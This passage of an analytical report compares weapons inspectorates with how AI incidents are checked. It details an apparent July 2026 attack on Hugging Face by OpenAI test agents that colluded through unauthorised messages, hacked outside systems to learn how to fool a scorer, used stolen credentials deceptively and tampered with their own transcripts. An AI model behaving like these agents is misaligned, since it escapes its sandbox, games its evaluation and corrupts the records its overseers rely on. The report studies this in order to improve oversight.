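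SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. But on 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported restrictions, imposed at Washington's request, that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

Washington says it fears Iran could use the images to attack American troops. That is a good reason for a short delay, because ships and troops move, but a weaker reason to withhold month-old pictures of a bombed school. Free images from the European Space Agency can still reveal widespread destruction. But Abdel-Ghani (2026) explains in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that without sharper commercial pictures, investigators struggle to identify the buildings and the weapons used. A government under suspicion can therefore obstruct an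 investigation in another country without controlling the territory.

### Synthetic images

Fake images of the US-Iran war spread while real satellite images were scarce. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. An Iranian newspaper, the Tehran Times, posted what it called satellite images of a wrecked American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 picture of a base in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. The same cars were parked in the same places in both versions. Planet's images did show damage to the American radar, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation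 online amid US-Iran war*.

Governments and their supporters can also exploit doubts about genuine footage. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that AI lets every side in a war cast permanent doubt on documented events. A military that has hit a school can claim that real footage of the strike is synthetic, and investigators then have to spend time proving that it is genuine.

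Fiorella (2025) writes in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation* that the established checks still work, but that investigators now waste more time on material they can never verify and must leave out. Comparing images from independent suppliers helps. In *OSINT Field Notes #13*, Strick (2026) describes a Russian military site that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest, but whose buildings were visible in other companies' images. This check becomes harder when the other suppliers withhold their images.

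AI can also speed up the work. The New York Times used it to search satellite images of southern Gaza for bomb craters in areas that Israel had told civilians were safe. The search found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs, and a reporter then checked each one by eye for false matches such as water towers.

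## What makes a verifier believed

Few people can check a laboratory result or work out where a video was filmed, so most judge a finding partly by who reports it. Political scientists have studied this mainly at the UN Security Council, whose approval governments often seek before using force. The Council votes on policies rather than testing samples, but the public has much the same problem with its votes as with an inspector's report. People see the verdict and have to guess whether the body would have reached it whatever the facts were.

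### Why a reluctant endorsement counts for more

In *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (2007), Chapman formally modeled a leader who proposes a change in foreign policy and knows how drastic it is, while the public doesn't. The leader can appeal directly to the public or first consult an international institution, whose deciding member also knows. Chapman argued that the institution's support is most convincing when that member prefers the status quo, because it would be hard to win over. Alexander Thompson had made a similar argument about the Security Council in 2006. Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that the Council was influential because its approval reassured other governments that a superpower was staying within agreed limits, whether or not the Council was a good judge of the facts.

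The argument about reluctance also applies to verifiers, and Bayes' rule shows how much difference it makes. Suppose an observer gives a claimed emergency a 30% chance of being real. If a body confirms true claims at rate t and false ones at rate f, the observer's belief after a confirmation should be

(0.3 × t) ÷ (0.3 × t + 0.7 × f).

All the rates below are invented. The captured body is under the accuser's influence.

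| Body | Confirms true claims | Confirms false claims | Belief if it confirms | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Captured | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Reluctant | 60% | 1% | 96% | 15% |

The reluctant body is the most persuasive when it confirms a claim, but it is a poor model for an inspectorate because it misses four in ten real emergencies and its refusal to confirm leaves half of the original suspicion in place. The captured body's confirmations are weak evidence, but its refusals are informative because they disappoint its patron. For example, the American-led Iraq Survey Group worked for a government that had gone to war over Iraq's alleged stockpiles of banned weapons, so its conclusion that there were none was hard to call anti-American.

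Observers also disagree about whether an inspectorate is neutral or captured. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should expect it to confirm 32.5% of false claims, and its confirmation would raise their belief in a claim from 30% to only about 56%. Serious doubt about inspectors therefore removes most of the effect of their confirmation, so a campaign against them can succeed without convincing anyone that they are corrupt. Two people who start at 30% but disagree about the inspectorate can end up at 89% and 40% after reading the same report, without either of them reasoning badly.

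Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012) showed in *Information and International Institutions Revisited* that Chapman's mathematics contained mistakes. The public in his model learned nothing from the leader's choice between acting alone and consulting the institution, although that choice can be informative. They solved the model again and found equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own, where the institution's leanings made no difference. In these equilibria, the public learns from an endorsement only that the leader would go ahead whatever the public thought, so it has no reason to change its mind. Fey and colleagues did not rule out other equilibria that fit Chapman's claims.

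They also pointed out that Chapman implicitly assumed the deciding member would say what it thought. That assumption is doubtful for a government on the Security Council, which can vote for tactical reasons. It is more reasonable for a designated laboratory, which risks losing that status if it misreports a test sample. An inspectorate's leaders have more freedom over emphasis and timing than a laboratory does.

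### Experiments and surveys

In a 2004 study of disputes from 1945 to 2001, Chapman and Dan Reiter found that American presidents gained up to nine more percentage points of approval after using force if the Security Council had supported them. Presidents may be more likely to win the Council's support for causes that are already popular, so its support did not necessarily cause the whole difference.

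Adam Berinsky tested more directly whether people are more likely to believe a source that speaks against its own interest. He used a false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who received care. A correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who had a political interest in letting the rumour spread, and readers' own party loyalties made little difference to this result. The subject is far from chemical weapons, but Berinsky could vary the source himself, which is impossible with data on past wars.

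People also disagree about which outsiders are neutral. In a nationally representative experiment in Tunisia in 2014, Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather told people about different groups of election observers. Observers from the Arab League did most to make the election credible. Western specialists had criticised the League's election monitoring, but Tunisians saw its observers as relatively capable and unbiased. An inspectorate's international reputation may therefore be a poor guide to how people in the country concerned will receive its report.

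Before publishing *Public opinion and international organizations* (2025), Dellmuth and Tallberg tested messages about five international organisations, none of them a weapons inspectorate, on almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did. Messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves, which is a disadvantage for an inspectorate that has to defend its own work. The effects were weaker for the UN and the European Union than for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

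The evidence is less encouraging for people already committed to a side. In October 2004, after the Iraq Survey Group had published its conclusions, the Program on International Policy Attitudes polled nearly 1,000 Americans. It found that 72% of President Bush's supporters still believed that Iraq had possessed banned weapons or a major programme to make them, compared with 26% of his opponent's supporters. However, 57% of Bush's supporters also thought the survey group had concluded that Iraq had such weapons or a major programme, so many were unaware of the actual finding rather than rejecting it.

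Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 American students a mock news story about Iraq's weapons. Some versions included the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and conservatives who read it were more likely than other conservatives to believe that Iraq had them. In a second study of 197 students, the researchers did not find this "backfire" among conservatives as a whole. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found that backfire was very rare. Corrections usually moved people on both sides towards the facts, though often without changing which politician or policy they supported.

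An inspector's finding can probably shift many partisans' views a little if they hear it accurately, which depends largely on politicians and journalists they already trust. No experiment has yet compared reactions to the same weapons finding when it comes from the OPCW, a national government or an open-source group. That comparison would be the most useful test for the cases here.

### Design features in practice

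Designers of inspection bodies rely on several features to earn trust. The cases test each feature roughly, but they cannot isolate the effect of any one, because inspectorates that differ in one respect usually differ in many others.

Testing the same sample in separate laboratories has the best record of making a verifier believed. If two laboratories each wrongly report a nerve agent 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. This advantage disappears if the sample was contaminated before it was divided. The UN published both laboratories' results for Ghouta even though they differed. After Khan Sheikhoun, Russia disputed how sarin had got into the town, which more laboratories could not settle, but did not seriously dispute that it had been there.

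A narrow mandate can also win wider agreement. Russia could vote for a resolution that acknowledged the findings on Ghouta because the inspectors had not named a culprit. But this left outsiders to work out who was responsible, sometimes from weak evidence.

Mixing nationalities on an inspection team is a less reliable way to make its findings believed. Diplomats said in 2013 that the UN team for Syria would leave out citizens of the Security Council's five permanent members, while Russia wanted Russian and Chinese experts included. Leaving out the great powers' citizens reduces suspicion of spying, but a government may trust the result less if none of its own people took part. Including experts from a suspected country makes a report less credible when they can block its wording, as WHO found in its joint study with China. Experts lent by governments can also keep working for those governments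 during inspections, as some of UNSCOM's did.

Because Bellingcat published its method, specialists could catch its error about the Russian satellite images of MH17. The OPCW kept its experts' full reports on Douma private, which gave critics an easy argument. Publication mainly helps people who can check the work, but journalists can then ask them what they think.

Some evidence from courts suggests that recorded dissent does less damage than officials fear. The political scientist Michael Salamone has argued from American survey evidence that divided Supreme Court rulings can help win public acceptance, because people on the losing side see that someone took their view seriously. SAGO recorded its disagreements over the origins of COVID-19, and China rejected part of its report anyway. The OPCW left out the Douma dissent and faced years of cover-up accusations. Neither case shows how undecided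 readers would have reacted if each body had done the opposite.

The IAEA has benefited from its past record. It was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with ElBaradei in 2005. In 2022 both Russia and Ukraine called on it to check the dirty-bomb claim. A good record takes a long time to build, though, because outsiders can't judge the inspectors' accuracy until they learn the truth independently. If the invasion had not opened Iraq to a thorough search, many people might still believe that ElBaradei had missed something.

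When an inspectorate is funded by assessment, every member owes a fixed share of the budget, so the inspectorate does not have to ask individual governments for donations. This helped the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, because a majority could put its costs in the regular budget over Russia's objections. The UN's evidence-gathering mechanism for Syria, the IIIM, started with voluntary donations, which made it easier to portray as a Western project. The UN moved it to the regular budget in 2020. A large contributor can still refuse to pay its share, and the OPCW's members faced that threat in 2002.

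### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Members unanimously gave him a second term in May 2000, a year before his first ended. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation, being confrontational and seeking inappropriate roles for it. Bustani believed the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and made an invasion harder to justify.

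The United States first asked Brazil to recall him, without success. In March 2002 it called for a vote of no confidence in the Executive Council, which also failed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. It then requested a special session of all the members. The organisation was already short of money, partly because governments had paid late. The United States, which owed 22% of the budget, made clear that it might stop paying if he stayed. On 22 April members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

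Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful. It held that governments could not remove the head of an international organisation on such vague grounds, because that would expose officials to political pressure. It awarded him his pay until May 2005, when his term would have ended, and 50,000 euros in further damages. By then his successor had been in the post for about a year.

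The ruling gives later Directors-General some legal protection but little in practice, because a government willing to pay compensation can still remove an official it dislikes if enough members vote with it or abstain. Bustani's theory about Iraq is harder to judge. The timing fits it, as does his removal by the government that invaded Iraq the following year. However, the UN and IAEA inspections that began seven months after his dismissal did not prevent the war, and OPCW inspectors probably would not have either.

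The United States failed when it tried something similar at the IAEA. It opposed a third term for ElBaradei, whose findings on Iraq had contradicted its own, and the Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had searched intercepts of his calls with Iranian diplomats for reasons to replace him. ElBaradei was also vulnerable to American pressure, but he kept his job because other governments did not join the campaign. The Board reappointed him by consensus in June 2005.

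### Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General

An inspectorate's head may also be influenced by the hope of a better job. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi in November 2025 to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and he continued to run the IAEA while campaigning, according to Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* A candidate needs at least nine Security Council votes and no veto from the five permanent members before the General Assembly makes the appointment. Grossi was therefore seeking support from Russia, whose troops occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and from the United States, which had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, while reporting on both situations.

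As a candidate facing five possible vetoes, Grossi has more reason to avoid offending anyone than to favour Washington, so the likelier danger is a report that leaves out an awkward fact or buries it in careful language. His briefing to the Security Council in late October 2026 is a small test of this. The IAEA's Board had voted 23 to three on 9 September to report Iran to the Council. Grossi told members that his inspectors still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium*. He also said that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites.

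The second point was inconvenient for President Trump, who was threatening new strikes, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Iran's envoy complained at the same meeting of a double standard that shielded the aggressor. Grossi's account contained something useful and something unwelcome for each side. An honest inspector might report this, but a careful candidate might also choose to say it, so the briefing cannot rule out the suspicion about him.

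The National (2026) described Grossi in July as widely regarded as the highest-profile contender for UN secretary-general. The Council tests support in straw polls, which are informal secret ballots in which members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate. In October it began using red ballots for the permanent members, and two of them opposed him (Boston 25 News, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*). In the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged him and eight discouraged him, including three permanent members (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline*, 2026).

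On 4 December the Council had still not chosen anyone. The Straits Times' *Ecuador’s Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* reported that Grossi was still a candidate but well short of the votes he needed, and that two diplomats thought the Emirati candidate, Lana Nusseibeh, was close to winning. If Grossi softened any findings to win votes, he gained little from it. The ballots do not show which governments opposed him or why.

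The IAEA could have avoided the problem by having a deputy run its politically sensitive work while Grossi campaigned, but it would have lost an experienced negotiator during a war with Iran, which is a serious drawback. A rule barring serving heads of inspectorates from seeking another elected UN post would be simpler, since candidates would know about it before taking the job. But it might deter ambitious people, some of whom are good at persuading governments to admit inspectors.

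### Whether partial trust is enough

No inspectorate is free of pressure from great powers, which pay much of the budget, can help remove the leadership, and can veto the consequences in the Security Council. Mehr News Agency reported in *Global consensus in opposition to Iran ‘non longer in place’* that Grossi told an American audience the Council's former consensus on Iran was gone and might not return "for a long, long time". A sceptic can argue from all this that no verifier can be neutral about a great power's claims. Even so, an inspectorate's findings can have value, because people can learn from a source they only partly trust.

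How much trust they need depends on what they are deciding. Take the earlier example, in which a body is either neutral or captured, and let q be the chance that it is neutral. It confirms false claims at a rate of

0.05q + 0.6(1 − q).

A confirmation can lift the observer's belief from 30% to 50% when q is only about 35%, but lifting it to 75% requires a q of about 84%. A government that half trusts the inspectors may therefore have good reason to demand answers, support further inspections or stop selling certain chemicals to the accused, but not to join a war.

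Governments without a firm side are the most likely to respond in this way, and there are often many of them. When the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, more than twice as many members abstained as voted against. Russia and Syria's other supporters could not be persuaded, but they were too few to block the penalty. But comparing votes can be misleading. The IAEA's Board censured Iran by a larger majority in September 2026 than in June 2025, but its membership had changed in between, so the increase does not show that any government changed its mind.

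A partly trusted finding can also constrain a government through domestic politics. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) describes the view that governments constrained by public opinion may change their policies to win outside approval. In territorial disputes between 1946 and 1995, opposition from an international organisation made governments less likely to escalate when they were also more accountable at home, but not by itself. An inspectorate's finding should therefore be harder to ignore for an elected prime minister than for a dictator who controls television, though it may still not be enough. On 18 March 2003, 139 of Tony Blair's own MPs backed an amendment stating that the case for war had not been made, and Britain invaded two days later.

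## Who has checked claims about AI incidents so far

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts without authorisation, or is said to have done so. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA or the OPCW, so outsiders mostly depend on the company that built the system and holds its records. The most detailed outside check so far followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself. OpenAI had been running them in a test of hacking skills.

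### From Hugging Face's report to OpenAI's admission

Most of the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It did not know which model powered the system, so it could show what kind of attacker was involved but not whose system it was.

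OpenAI did not know at first who was behind the attack on Hugging Face either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI's staff found that the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

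The admission is strong evidence of who was responsible, because it was embarrassing and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. It is weaker evidence of the extent of the incident, which OpenAI was still investigating. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also used accounts on four other services. The next day it said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check what the agents had done to computer networks, and that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, would assess the agents' behaviour.

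OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, alongside a separate one by METR and Redwood. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant these messages were.

### Six days inside OpenAI

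The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI limited the period the investigators could examine to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed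 them to quote only 30 extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

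The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce passing answers, but wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

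Repeat visits improved the evidence. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did and reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. They tested its completeness by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. If one message in 20 had come from an agent missing from the set, the chance of catching at least one would have been

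1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The test is good evidence that no large group was missing, but it could have missed a small one. If a group of agents wrote 1% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include none of theirs more than a third of the time. The test also could not have detected agents that had communicated only elsewhere.

The investigators did not assess earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response, all of which were outside the agreed scope. They could not say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

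### Records that the agents may have altered

The investigators at OpenAI had to rely on records that the suspects had been trying to change, whereas the OPCW's inspectors in Douma sealed their samples on camera.

At least 20% of the agents in the data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some succeeded in making a transcript show a different action from the one they had taken. The investigators found small, easily spotted alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search that produced the figure missed several cases they already knew about. Wijk and colleagues report that in the cases they saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. A false entry can still mislead a human investigator.

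OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control over the system that stored the messages to make editing or deleting them feasible. The investigators saw failed attempts to do this but no successful ones. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the collection, but could not rule it out.

They argued that if agents had completely erased evidence, there should also be signs of partly successful attempts, and they found none. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since their transcripts ended before the agents gained their greatest access. Comparison with outside records is more reassuring, because Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. METR has since argued, in an October post, that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour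 as critical security infrastructure.

### AI tools that believed the agents

Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to accept the agents' view of events.

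In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The tool that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second tool to review it, that tool suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous".

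Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate laboratories. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no instance of it. A model from another developer would have been a better second reader, though it might have shared some weaknesses.

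Some findings depend on these tools more than others. The total number of messages comes mainly from counting, and the investigators identified who wrote many of them. Their account of why agents joined the attack relies more on summaries and selected extracts. The investigators warned that these might portray the agents too favorably or exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated.

### Whether OpenAI limited the inquiry

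The same New York Times article reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the single week of the attack. The formal period was longer, but the data the investigators used came from that week. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said they had covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

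An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visits and sharing more data when the investigators found gaps. But the spokesperson did not explain why the inquiry had to stop on 13 July, when agents were still active inside the company's systems.

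OpenAI called the investigation independent, which is a fair description of its conclusions. The investigators stood by them, and they contradicted part of the company's first account. But the investigators depended on OpenAI for access, which it could have refused. They acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from admitting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. WHO faced a similar problem in Wuhan, although OpenAI, unlike the Chinese experts there, did not co-write the conclusions.

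Outsiders soon found material that the agreed scope had left out. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI's agents to communicate with one another. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted METR and Redwood's access to any information, and when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate. The posts are public, so anyone can examine them, as Bellingcat did with videos of the missile launcher in Ukraine. But the letter describes the agents as "identifying themselves as OpenAI", and anyone can write that in a post. OpenAI's logs could confirm whether its agents wrote them.

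### How other claims compare

Most other companies' claims have had even less outside scrutiny. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's public report included no technical traces, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, and sceptical security researchers asked for some that other organisations could look for in their own records. Such traces could have confirmed the break-ins, but only Anthropic's logs could show how much of the work Claude had done.

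Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the company had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had reached real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic mainly blamed a mistake in setting up the tests. That explanation is the less damaging one for Anthropic, and it leaves open why one model carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. TechFeed reported in September that Anthropic had asked METR to investigate. By 5 November METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but its publications list included no report devoted to these incidents.

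| Claim | Who asserted it | Who checked it | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Transcripts, messages and interviews that OpenAI provided |
| Posts on a German website | Outside researchers | Anyone who reads the posts | Public posts, without OpenAI's logs |
| AI-run espionage, November 2025 | Anthropic | No outsider with access to the logs, as far as is publicly known | Anthropic's public report |
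| Claude's test breaches, July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic; METR asked to investigate | Anthropic's own records |
| Google incident | The press | Google, which confirmed it | Google's own records |

METR had also documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents in a May 2026 report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and confidential information for that broader study. It gave METR experience across companies, but it too depended on their cooperation.

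### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR published a proposal for more thorough inquiries on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether they would have gone further. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the models' training, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause.

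The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
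| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

The most serious limitation was that the investigators did not have access to the model. They could read what the agents had done but could not change the test and see whether the agents would do it again. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too, which is a sensible precaution. It did not say it had deleted the model, so a later test may still be possible.

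METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour disappears. This could provide much better evidence of a cause than a transcript, because an agent's stated reasoning may not reveal what it learned in training. But repeating even part of a large model's training is expensive, so these tests would probably suit only the worst incidents.

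### Whether any government has checked for itself

As of late 2026, no government or international body appears to have published a check of a company's claim about an AI incident based on access it obtained under its own authority. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in September that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

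Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, which may have gathered evidence that it has not made public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Preserving the records may prove more useful than the briefing, because a later investigator can still read the logs. The Senate also opened an investigation, and on 30 September it received written testimony from Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had seen only the material that OpenAI allowed it to see.

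In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry followed an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Legislators can question witnesses and request documents, but they would need technical staff to interpret logs as large as those from the Hugging Face attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, came closer to having its own evidence when it reported unauthorised behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing in the summer of 2026. However, it was not checking a company's account of an incident.

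The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in its public monitor. The entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, and a notice warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. The entry is therefore not international confirmation of the incidents.

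## Designing an independent verifier for AI incidents

METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. Several governments and groups of scientists now want an international body with powers of its own. Most of their plans concern rules for developing AI and would need adapting before such a body could check whether a claimed incident happened.

### The proposals

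In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed that UN members work towards an institution to set standards and help with verification, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Støre compared it to the IAEA. People who talk about an "IAEA for AI" usually mean inspectors, but Wasil also points to the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information during a nuclear emergency. An AI version could pass on a government's warning quickly, but it would not check whether the warning was true by doing so.

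In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems with hacking skills. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to become public eventually. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compared the idea to independent investigations of aviation accidents.

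An accident investigation does more than a registry, which can record claims without checking them. Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. Investigators try to prevent the next crash and leave blame to the courts. This approach would suit an accident involving a company's AI model better than a suspected attack by a foreign state, where governments mainly want to know who did it.

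Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, propose a new organisation with the same institutional structure as the OPCW. In their data on 33 treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The new body would therefore continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. It would inspect the largest facilities routinely, and others when something looked abnormal or a member asked.

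According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board thought outsiders might soon be able to check how much computing power a developer of advanced AI uses, where its machines are, where its training data came from, and whether it follows its safety procedures. The Board thought outsiders could not yet reliably verify what a model is capable of or how it reached a particular output, which an incident investigator often needs to know.

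Two further proposals rely on national agencies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that American developers be required to report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then demand documents and access to the model, find the cause, and order changes across the industry.

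### Objections and replies

Nuclear weapons require special materials, and tiny traces of these can expose a secret programme. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that IAEA-style inspection would fail for AI because AI is software with many uses and is hard to contain once developers release it openly. Fenin reports that Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy also thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because AI's spread is hard to control.

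Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that the supply of AI chips is easier to monitor than nuclear supply because it depends on single companies such as TSMC, which makes the chips, and ASML, which makes the machines for producing them. This argument is good for training the largest models but weak for incidents, because someone can run a copied model on a few rented machines. But an attack leaves commands, malware and network records with its victim, whoever owns the model. Easy copying therefore makes it hard to identify who was responsible, but interferes much less with establishing that harm occurred.

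AI's dual uses are also less of a problem for incident investigation than for arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. An incident investigator can mostly avoid that judgement and ask what a system did at a particular time.

Skilled staff would be expensive. According to the Uppsala group, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty engineers at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, which governments could afford if they wanted to. Borrowing engineers from companies or intelligence services would be cheaper, but the experts lent to UNSCOM helped discredit it, and a borrowed engineer could carry one company's secrets to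 another.

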